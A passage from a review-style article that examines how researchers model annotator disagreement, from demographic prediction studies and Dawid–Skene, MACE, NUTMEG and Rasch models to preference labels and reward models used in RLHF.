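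Occhipinti and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 70B, rate the comment in the role of a man and then of a woman. Its ratings averaged about 0.36 as a man and 0.05 as a woman, a large gap that did not appear between the real groups. Across 23 models and three tasks, adding a demographic profile to the prompt tended to move ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most of all for offensiveness.

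### Predicting labels from a profile or from a person

If demographic groups had settled perspectives, a model should predict someone's labels better when it knows their group. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each person, trained on that person's labels. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept these extra layers, but the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random.

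Models given the annotators' real groups did no better than models given shuffled groups. For women's labels, the models scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled groups, on a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight. No difference for any group was significant. But the basic model had already learned from an average of about 17 labels per person, so the experiment shows only that group membership adds little once some of a person's labels are known. Group membership may still help predict the labels of people whose labels the model has not seen.

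In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each label. Some versions were given only the text. Others were also given the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

When the model was tested on new texts labelled by annotators from its training data, demographic details improved its predictions, but each annotator's ID number improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID alone. When the annotators were new to the model, the demographic details hardly helped.

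These results are compatible if the model used the details to recognise individual annotators, as it could if, for example, only one was a Black woman in her early forties with a graduate degree. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by separating annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data from those with a common combination. The details helped with annotators who had unique combinations and gave no consistent benefit for the others.

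The offensiveness and politeness data in this test came from Pei and Jurgens, who had found significant group differences in them. The same labels can therefore show both a difference between group averages and a failure to predict individuals, as in the example of the two age groups. The failure doesn't prove that background is irrelevant, because all the annotators were American, the survey covered only four traits, and a model can miss patterns that exist. An earlier study led by Eve Fleisig found the opposite, that demographic details improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

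*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language-understanding datasets that relied on a small number of crowdworkers to write many examples. Models did better when given the identity of the worker who wrote each example, and they could recognise the most productive workers. They often did worse on examples from workers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Geva and colleagues called this annotator bias and recommended using different annotators for training and testing. The workers had written the text as well as the answers, so a model could learn a person's phrasing without learning how that person judges a sentence.

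An annotator's ID number is similarly weak evidence about why annotators disagree, because it improves predictions for anyone who labels consistently, whether from prejudice, habit or a considered view. The results equally weaken the claim that annotators speak for their demographic groups and the assumption that a white annotator must be penalising African American English, but they don't show which individuals a project should trust.

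### Individual differences under written rules

Most of these studies asked annotators for their opinions. Two from 2026 gave annotators a written standard and reached different conclusions about how much the individual annotator affects the labels.

For *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) had four university students score answers that people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about covid-19. The students scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how well it matched official health guidance. Differences between questions accounted for 33.7% of the variation in scores, and differences between annotators for only 1.1%. Kellert and colleagues infer that the disagreement comes more from the task than from the annotators.

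That does not follow, because variation in scores is not the same as disagreement. If all four students agreed that everyone got one question right and another wrong, differences between questions would account for all the variation and nobody would have disagreed. The 1.1% does show that none of the students was much stricter than the rest overall. This may be because of the official answers, their training, or their all being undergraduates at the same university. They still disagreed about particular answers, with agreement (weighted kappa) of 0.42 to 0.70 on the seven main questions.

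Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found large differences between individual annotators in judging sexism, despite detailed guidelines that defined it and illustrated eight types. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in it were sexist. All nine annotators were born and lived in the country whose dialect they labelled, held its nationality, and were between 20 and 31 years old.

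| Annotators | Comments labelled sexist, lowest to highest annotator | Comments on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 32.4% to 36.2% | 70.5% |
| Saudi | 36.7% to 49.2% | 62.2% |
| Moroccan | 33.2% to 55.3% | 65.2% |

Carelessness is an unlikely cause of the disagreement. Every annotator labelled at least 95% of the hidden test comments correctly, and when shown a comment again, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. Nationality can't explain a 22-point gap among three Moroccan annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators had different thresholds for sexism, but note that the test comments were clear cases, which don't show how people judge borderline ones.

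Some of these thresholds may be biased, because the annotators had a written definition and one who lets stereotypes about women pass is ignoring part of it. Other comments require interpreting the definition. In one, an Egyptian commenter tells another woman that the hijab is a duty for Muslim women and not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators labelled it not sexist, but GPT-5.6 Terra, working from the same definition, labelled it sexist. Of the 89 comments that only this model flagged as sexist against the majority label, 35 were religious advice or advice about modesty. Bazaid and Zubiaga say that their data can't show whether the model is biased towards religious content or reads gender norms differently from the annotators.

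Bazaid and Zubiaga's recruitment of annotators may have made such agreement more likely. In a first pilot, they accepted anyone living in the right country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. They then added the requirements for nationality and place of birth. These helped ensure that annotators knew the dialect and culture, but may also have excluded people who understood the comments and judged them differently. The three Egyptians who remained labelled only Egyptian comments, so their low rate of "sexist" labels could come from the comments or from the annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have each country's annotators label some of the other countries' comments, which would help show which explanation is right.

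## Statistical models of the sources of disagreement

If annotators with different habits label some of the same items, a statistical model can estimate separately how the items and the annotators influence the labels. The researcher specifies how a label might arise, for instance from the text, the annotator's habits and chance, then finds the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable. The result depends on the model's assumptions. Any label that differs from an item's true label counts as a mistake, unless the model allows the item to have several true labels.

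### One hidden truth per item

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published the model from which most later ones descend. They wanted to know how often each observer made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Their data came from five anaesthetists, but the model works equally well for five annotators. It has three sets of unknowns: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and a table of error rates for each annotator. One annotator's table might look like this:

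| True label | Says "offensive" | Says "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 90% | 10% |
| Not offensive | 30% | 70% |

An annotator who labels 90% of offensive messages and 30% of inoffensive ones "offensive" is too harsh. That label is three times as likely for an offensive message as for an inoffensive one, while "not offensive" is seven times as likely for an inoffensive message as for an offensive one (70% against 10%). The model therefore gives more weight to this annotator's "not offensive" labels than to their "offensive" ones, which a majority vote can't do.

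Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the model in modern notation. The probability that item i belongs to category k, given its labels, is proportional to

πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of items in category k, yᵢⱼ is the label annotator j gave, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the probability that annotator j gives that label when the truth is k. The true labels and the error rates are both unknown, and each is needed to calculate the other. Dawid and Skene therefore used expectation–maximization, which starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

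The labels alone can't establish that annotators are right more often than wrong. If a researcher swapped the two true categories throughout and swapped the rows of every error table to match, the model would fit the labels exactly as well. Researchers therefore assume that annotators are mostly right. The default in Pullin and colleagues' software is equivalent to about eight imaginary earlier ratings in each category, 60% of them correct. So if most annotators penalise a dialect, the model treats them as accurate and the few who don't as too lenient. Pullin and colleagues say they want to estimate the true category only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

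Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, simplified the model to identify crowdworkers who answer without reading. In MACE, each annotator has some probability of paying attention to an item and giving the true label. Otherwise, they pick from a habitual mix of labels, which may be random or may consist only of the first option on the screen. The probability of paying attention is the annotator's trustworthiness.

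MACE assumes that attentive workers always choose the correct label. Hovy and colleagues admit that this is not always true, and say they assumed it to keep the model simple. As a result, MACE can learn only habits that are unrelated to the correct label. It cannot represent someone who reads carefully but penalises a dialect, so it counts their labels on messages in that dialect as inattention.

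MACE works well on tasks with an answer key. On three crowdsourced datasets that experts had also labelled, its trust scores correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for workers' simple rate of agreement with others. In an entailment task, MACE recovered the right label for 93% of the items, compared with 90% for a majority vote. Hovy and colleagues warn against deleting annotators for low agreement, because removing the biggest outlier always raises the agreement score, until only one annotator is left.

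*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six such models on four datasets, partly by how well they recovered gold labels. Tests against gold labels show which model best recovers a single correct label for each item, but not whether the items in a task have a single correct label.

### Ten labels from two groups

Suppose ten people label one message. Eight belong to group A and say "not offensive", and two belong to group B and say "offensive". Each person labels carelessly 10% of the time, choosing between the two labels at random. A careless choice is right half the time, so each person gives the true label with probability 0.95 and the wrong one with probability 0.05. Any label is therefore 19 times as likely if it is true as if it is false.

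If everyone shares one truth, the probability of the ten labels is

truth is "not offensive": 0.95⁸ × 0.05²

truth is "offensive": 0.05⁸ × 0.95²

The first is 19⁶ times the second, so "not offensive" is favored by about 47 million to 1. Under these assumptions an attentive person never gives a false label, so the two people in group B must have been careless. If they differ from group A on many messages, their trust scores will fall and their labels will count for little.

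Now suppose each group has its own correct label. Group A's labels then provide no evidence about the correct label for group B. The two labels from group B favour "offensive" by 0.95² to 0.05², or 361 to 1, so both people in group B were probably paying attention.

A researcher can also compare how probable the two models make the ten labels. If each truth was equally likely to be either label beforehand, the labels are about 181 times as probable with a separate truth for each group as with one truth for everyone. If all ten people had said "not offensive", the labels would have been about twice as probable with one truth. Two careless people are therefore an unlikely explanation for the split, but the comparison doesn't include the possibility that everyone in group B has the same bias.

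### A truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extended MACE by giving every item a separate true label for each group of annotators. In their model, annotators who are paying attention always give their own group's label. They call any other label "spam", whatever caused it. The researcher has to specify which group each annotator belongs to.

They first tested NUTMEG on simulated data because they could not know what each annotator really thought in real data. They created 500 items with two possible labels and 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. They made a chosen share of the items "divisive", meaning that the true label for one group was the opposite of the true label for the other. Each annotator had their own rate of carelessness, and the average rate ranged from 0 to 25% across the simulations. Every item received five labels.

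As the share of divisive items grew, models that assume one true label per item kept finding the majority's label but increasingly missed the minority's. NUTMEG recovered both, though less accurately for the minority. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues point out that someone using an older model could wrongly conclude that good annotators were bad.

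Few of the labels came from the minority. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items would have no minority label (0.8⁵) and another two-fifths would have exactly one. NUTMEG estimates a group's missing labels from other items on which the observed group has the same estimated label. If a group has only one label on an item, a single careless answer can be mistaken for the whole group's view. This helps explain why NUTMEG overestimated the share of divisive items when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. In another simulation, reaching 92% accuracy took five labels per item with a 30% minority and would have taken more than fifteen with a 10% minority.

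The simulation followed NUTMEG's assumptions: two groups, one truth in each, and random carelessness. It fairly tests whether NUTMEG can find such a pattern, but real annotators may not fit it. So Ivey and colleagues also used Pei and Jurgens's ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They trained a small language model on NUTMEG's labels for each demographic group and compared its predictions with the labels of annotators outside the training data. For politeness, this model did better than models trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every annotator's separate labels. For offensiveness, no method did significantly better than another.

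Ivey and colleagues take the second result to mean that the offensiveness labels don't vary systematically by group. This is hard to reconcile with Pei and Jurgens's own analysis, in which the gap between Black and white annotators was wider for offensiveness than for politeness. The group gaps probably exist but are much smaller than the differences within each group. Ivey and colleagues allow for this by saying that other sources of variation may have had more influence.

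### When a shared bias becomes a truth

NUTMEG can separate disagreement between groups from random carelessness, but it can't separate a group's interpretation from its bias, because it treats any label the group consistently gives as that group's true label.

In the ten-person example, suppose the task's rule makes "not offensive" the correct label and both people in group B penalise the dialect. If they call messages like this one offensive 95% of the time, the ten labels have a probability of 0.95⁸ × 0.95², or about 0.60. The probability is the same if "offensive" is the true label for group B and its members are careless 10% of the time. NUTMEG can represent only the second case, so it would estimate that both people are competent, and any classifier trained to predict group B's views would learn to penalise the dialect.

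The same thing happens when one group doesn't know a relevant fact, as with the student who mistook a message of mourning for a threat. NUTMEG would treat that group's mistake as a second correct answer.

NUTMEG also assumes a single truth within each group, so it does not preserve minority views there. If nine people in a group say "not offensive" and the tenth, who knows the dialect best, says "offensive", the model treats the tenth answer as careless. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification and that real groups vary more.

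Researchers can group annotators by how they label instead of by demographics. Tian and Zhu, in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, proposed an early model for tasks with several reasonable answers, in which workers who answer alike form a school. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree and describes the clusters as perspectives. It contrasts this with earlier work such as a 2014 model by Venanzi and colleagues, which also sorted crowdworkers into communities but used them to estimate reliability. The two approaches could produce the same cluster, with one treating it as a shared perspective and the other as a sign of how reliable its members are.

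Cultural consensus theory partly addresses this problem by modeling bias separately. As *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) explains, researchers use the theory when they know neither the answers nor who is knowledgeable, and they infer each person's knowledge from how close that person's answers are to the group's. The model also estimates two response biases for each person. One shifts all their answers up or down the scale, and the other stretches or shrinks them. Later versions allow more than one consensus, so they can represent someone who both belongs to a different culture and tends to avoid the ends of the scale. But the model separates out only biases in how people use the scale, so a prejudice shared by everyone in a culture remains part of the consensus.

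### Rater severity

Models from educational testing similarly account for how each rater uses a scale. An examiner who marks harshly gives lower marks to every essay, and a many-facet Rasch model estimates that harshness and adjusts candidates' scores for it. Chris Kennedy and colleagues applied the method to hate speech in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They had 11,143 US crowdworkers rate 50,070 comments on ten questions, such as how disrespectful, dehumanising or violent a comment was.

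For each question, the model concerns a rater's choice between one step of the scale, k, and the step below it:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = h − d − s − tₖ

The left side is the log odds that the rater chooses the higher step. On the right, h is how hateful the comment is, d is how extreme the question is (few comments score highly on "genocide"), s is the rater's severity, and tₖ is how hard it is to reach that step. A severe rater here is one who is slow to call something hateful, and so seldom gives high ratings.

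If d and tₖ are zero for a yes-or-no question and the prank message has an h of 0.5, a rater with a severity of −1 says yes with log-odds of 1.5, a probability of 82%. A rater with a severity of +1 says yes with log-odds of −0.5, a probability of 38%. These two raters will often disagree even if they understand the message the same way.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters need not give a comment the same rating, as long as each rater is consistent. The model predicts disagreement between two raters who differ greatly in severity, so a low kappa in that case does not indicate poor data.

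If one person rates only mild comments and another only vicious ones, the raters' severity can't be separated from differences between the comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each comment to four raters and mixed the batches so that overlapping comments linked all the raters. Each rater also saw six comments from a common reference set. The estimated reliability was 94% for both the comments' scores and the raters' severities.

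Severity has meaning only in comparison with other raters. If a researcher added one point to the hatefulness (h) of every comment and one point to the severity (s) of every rater, h − s and every prediction would stay the same. The model can show that one rater is slower than another to call a comment hateful, but if the whole pool is too slow, the labels will look the same as if the comments were milder. The model also gives each rater one severity for all comments, so it needs another term to represent a rater whose severity differs for one dialect or one group of targets.

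### Ratings of comments about one's own group

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues added that term in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022). Kennedy's corpus records each annotator's race and the group each comment targets, so they could use three methods to test whether people rate comments about their own group differently.

The first approach was to fit the model twice, once to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and once to 7,333 annotations of comments targeting white people. This gave each annotator who had rated both kinds two severities, and the difference between them was the annotator's "lean". Among Black annotators, the median lean was 0.35 towards seeing hate in comments about Black people, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^0.35, or 1.42. Among white annotators, the median lean gave a multiplier of 0.97. Leans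 varied widely within both groups, and the difference between liberals and conservatives was statistically much clearer than the difference between Black and white annotators.

The multipliers, 1.42 for Black annotators and 0.97 for white annotators, are equally consistent with Black annotators seeing hate that isn't there and with white annotators missing hate that is. Severity is relative to the pool, and white annotators were the largest group in it, so a typical white annotator will be close to the pool's average whatever that average is.

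The second method gave each annotator a separate adjustment for each target group. The leans from the two methods correlated at 0.77, but most individual adjustments were not significantly different from zero. This may only be because each annotator had rated few comments.

The third method replaced the individual adjustments with 64 adjustments, one for each combination of annotator race and comment target. Annotators were more likely to give higher ratings when a comment targeted their own race. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators but not for Latinx annotators, although they gave plenty of ratings. The tests depend on knowing whom a comment targets, which annotators had also labeled, with only moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.60 and 0.75).

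Sachdeva and colleagues call these patterns "sensitivity" because "bias" would imply a true rating, which they don't believe exists. They welcome sensitivity when it helps people who face hate speech and reject it when it reinforces white supremacy. They also recommend that projects train majority annotators to be as sensitive as minority ones, since the majority lacks the relevant experience. That recommendation may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the model. The model uses the same kind of term for white annotators' sensitivity to comments about white people as for Black annotators' sensitivity to comments about Black people, and the two effects were equally clear statistically. Sachdeva and colleagues distinguish them using their knowledge of who hate speech has historically targeted.

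### Item, annotator, occasion and interpretation

In the models so far, a label that differs from the truth is either a slip or a habit, and the truth belongs to everyone or to a group. In April 2026, Robert Chew and colleagues proposed a framework, in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, with a separate term for each person's interpretation of each item. They began with measurement theory, which treats an observation as a true value plus error. When annotator i labels item j on occasion t and the item has a single truth, the label reflects

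μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

To allow for differing interpretations, they replace the single truth μⱼ with a personal one, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. The full model is

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

where f turns these influences into one of the available labels.

| Term | What it covers | In the case of the prank message |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | The reading of the item that people share | Most people hear mild teasing |
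| δᵢⱼ | One annotator's own stable reading of that item | One person always pictures a jeering stranger |
| βⱼ | Difficulty or ambiguity that affects everyone | The thread is missing |
| ρᵢ | One annotator's stable habits across items | One person misses every joke |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Passing influences on one occasion | One person is tired and hits the wrong key |

The occasion term corresponds to accidental annotation error. The annotator term resembles bias and the personal term resembles interpretation, but the boundary between these two isn't firm. Chew and colleagues list a strict or permissive labelling style among the annotator's habits, ρᵢ, but they also illustrate the personal term, δᵢⱼ, with two people who have different thresholds for calling "You're being ridiculous" offensive. If one person has a stricter threshold for every item, a researcher could assign the difference to either term.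 A dialect penalty is stable and affects only some items, so it fits best under δᵢⱼ, where it would count as part of that annotator's personal truth even though it looks like bias.

If a task has only one correct answer, they recommend correcting for stable differences between annotators or giving some annotators less weight, but if it has more than one, they regard those differences as meaningful. They tested a method for telling which kind of task a dataset represents, using VariErr, whose four annotators had judged their own and one another's explanations.

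### Two definitions of error

Chew and colleagues counted errors in two ways. The first assumed that each item had a single true label, and counted as an error any label other than the one whose explanations the annotators had most often accepted. The second assumed that the truth could differ between annotators, and counted as an error any label whose explanation the annotator later rejected. They then estimated how much the log-odds of an error varied between items and between annotators.

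| Standard deviation of the effect | Single truth | Individual truths |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |

They infer from the second column that disagreement mostly reflects stable tendencies of annotators, not difficult items. But that column measures how often people rejected their own explanations, not how often they disagreed, and the 1.19 means some did so far more often than others. Those people could have labelled more carelessly in the first round or judged more strictly in the second, and the column can't separate the two because the same four people did both. When Chew and colleagues later estimated the two roles separately, the annotators differed greatly as judges and hardly at all as labellers, so most of the 1.19 probably reflects differences in how strictly they reviewed.

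They also found that annotators rejected fewer of their own labels on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68), and suggest that people found their own decisions on these items coherent even when others disagreed. The lower rejection rate follows partly from the definition of ambiguity, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators accepted explanations for more than one label, and each rejection makes that less likely.

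The evidence for variation between occasions is weaker still. VariErr's annotators labelled each item only once, so Chew and colleagues scored each label under two rules and treated the two scores as two occasions. Under the first rule, a label was an error if it differed from the consensus. The second rule also took account of whether the explanation made sense, and a label that differed from the consensus counted as "no error" if its explanation had been rejected. The annotator who labelled the newspaper item "entailment" and later withdrew it would be wrong on the first occasion but not on the second. The variation between these "occasions" (a standard deviation of 0.22) comes from the scoring, so it can't show that anyone was tired or distracted. Chew and colleagues' claim to have found all their components in the data is therefore too strong.

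### The diagnostic

To find out whether a task has one truth or many, Chew and colleagues look at who accepts whose labels. They model the log-odds that judge k accepts labeler i's label for item j as

α + labelerᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

The constant α sets the average rate of acceptance. The labeler term measures how acceptable a labeler's labels are in general, the judge term measures how readily a judge accepts labels, and the item term measures how readily judges accept labels for an item. The pair term is positive if judge k accepts labeler i's work more often than the other terms predict, as might happen if the two think alike.

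The variances of these terms are supposed to distinguish the two kinds of task. If there is one truth, the item variance should be much larger than the other three, because people struggle with the same items and otherwise behave alike. If there are individual truths, the labeler and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance. These are the results for VariErr:

| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
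|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeler–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeler | 0.02 | 1% |

VariErr does not meet Chew and colleagues' own criterion for individual truths, although they conclude that it fits individual truths better than a single truth. The criterion requires the pair and labeler variances to be much larger than the item variance, but the item variance is about four times the pair variance and 47 times the labeler variance. The data don't meet the criterion for a single truth either, because the judge variance exceeds the item variance. The result is a mixture, which Chew and colleagues expect of most tasks.

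They base their conclusion mainly on the judges. When they describe individual truths, they also cite large differences between judges as a sign of persistent bias, reliability or interpretation, although their formula leaves judges out. Those differences are substantial in VariErr. An average judge accepts about 91% of labels, compared with about 76% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and about 97% for one a standard deviation more lenient. But a judge who accepts nearly every explanation may just have a low standard for what "makes sense", which is little evidence of how that person reads a premise and a hypothesis.

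The pair variance is better evidence for differing interpretations, since it shows that acceptance depends on who is judging whom. But it is also the term most open to other explanations. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judge their own labels, so the variance would also reflect any tendency to be easier or harder on oneself.

All of these figures except the item variance are rough, because there were only four annotators. Even if the model had measured each judge's strictness perfectly, a variance of 1.16 among four people would be compatible with a true variance from below 0.5 to above 15. With four different students, the judge variance might well have been lower than the item variance.

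Chew and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, calling the diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of, human label variation". Two annotators might accept each other's labels because they had the same training, or because they both rely too heavily on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. Experts might also agree with other experts, and novices with other novices. Chew and colleagues ask for studies with more annotators and repeated labels, which would give more precise estimates of the variances. But to learn why a pair agrees, a researcher would have to read the explanations that both accept and others reject, and compare them with the task's definition of entailment.

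## Preference labels used to train language models

To collect preference labels, chatbot developers show annotators a prompt and two possible answers and ask them to pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score well.

A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores r(A) and r(B) into the probability that an annotator will prefer answer A:

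P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of A on many similar pairs. A reward model trained on every label fits best when it scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted 60% preference for A. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the minority labels are discarded and the model learns a wider gap. A has the higher score in both cases, so a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will almost always give answers like A, even to people who would have preferred B.

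### A choice without a rule

Preference labelling rarely comes with a written standard. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. The workers' choices matched the researchers' about 63% of the time, a kappa of only about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%.

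The question is mostly descriptive in Röttger and colleagues' terms, so by the task's own standard a sincere preference isn't biased. But the developer turns the annotators' preferences into a single scale of quality and applies it to every user, as if the annotators had been following a rule. In many datasets, annotators also judge responses to requests that somebody else wrote, and have to guess what that person wanted.

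Some preference labels are still plainly wrong. Anthropic's researchers did state one rule, that lying isn't helpful, but workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Many of them would probably have chosen differently if they had clicked the links.

### What divides the annotators

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. HelpSteer2's creators had left the most disputed pairs out of the published data, so Zhang and colleagues put them back, for a total of about 12,000 pairs.

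Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had an annotator who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then read a sample of the split pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

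| Cause | What annotators may differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
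| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
| Answer against refusal | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Flaws in the answers | How much an invented fact or other mistake matters | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt asks the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. In one answer, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it imitates the program's command prompt. Both answers follow the prompt, under different interpretations of "pretend".

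Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its last row covers flaws in the answers and no row covers annotators' mistakes. If someone meant to choose the short answer but clicked on the long one, the researchers would probably attribute the split to verbosity. Sandri and colleagues' linguist had the same difficulty with careless labels on political tweets. Zhang and colleagues also sampled only pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the table doesn't show whether differences in length are less common when annotators agree.

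### What reward models do with split pairs

A reward model that reflected annotator disagreement would give similar scores to two answers that annotators were split on. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models didn't do this. One model trained on HelpSteer2's merged labels scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they disagreed strongly. Training on every annotator's label instead of merged ones didn't solve the problem.

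Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean and a variance, so the difference between two answers' scores also has a distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more counts as a strong preference. If the mean difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while about 23% will strongly prefer one answer and another 23% will strongly prefer the other. A single score per answer can't distinguish these cases, because the mean difference is zero in both.

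The new models predicted individual choices about as well as the standard ones and were better at identifying disputed pairs. Given one strongly disputed pair and one that annotators agreed on, the best model for HelpSteer2 would pick out the disputed pair 65% of the time. The standard models would do so 44% to 49% of the time across the two datasets, slightly worse than guessing. However, a wide spread of scores does not show what caused it.

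### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Both readings of disagreement assume that the annotator had a view to express. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many preference labels express no view, or only one the annotator made up on the spot. They object that researchers debate how to combine preferences without first checking that the labels express preferences.

Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no preference to report, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these 14, a person scored a neutral answer about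 whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

These classes are the researchers' interpretations. They classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classed all 18 cases involving small talk as non-attitudes. The person who rated the greeting might instead have been careless with the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a sample chosen for inconsistency can't show how common non-attitudes are.

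They also studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, it shouldn't push the ratings in one direction. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain some of the difference in ratings. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes.

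Hesitation is another sign that some people have no firm preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of answers, and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two at least twice. Developers often discard weak preferences for this reason. When ten people repeated their choices for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they changed a larger share of their slight preferences than of their strong ones, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This filtering removes many unstable labels but keeps the pairs on which annotators strongly preferred different answers.

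### When both answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this by letting 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, many about religion, language or politics. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. A reward model trained to favour a single winner would score the other answers lower.

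Chua and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different cultural and practical viewpoints, each of which makes a different answer valid. Their main example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The 79% doesn't establish that explanation, though. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would still have left about 80% of prompts with two or more answers that had majority support. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If the researchers had required a single choice, those two might have picked different answers even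 though they both found both answers acceptable.

### Keeping the variation or removing noise first

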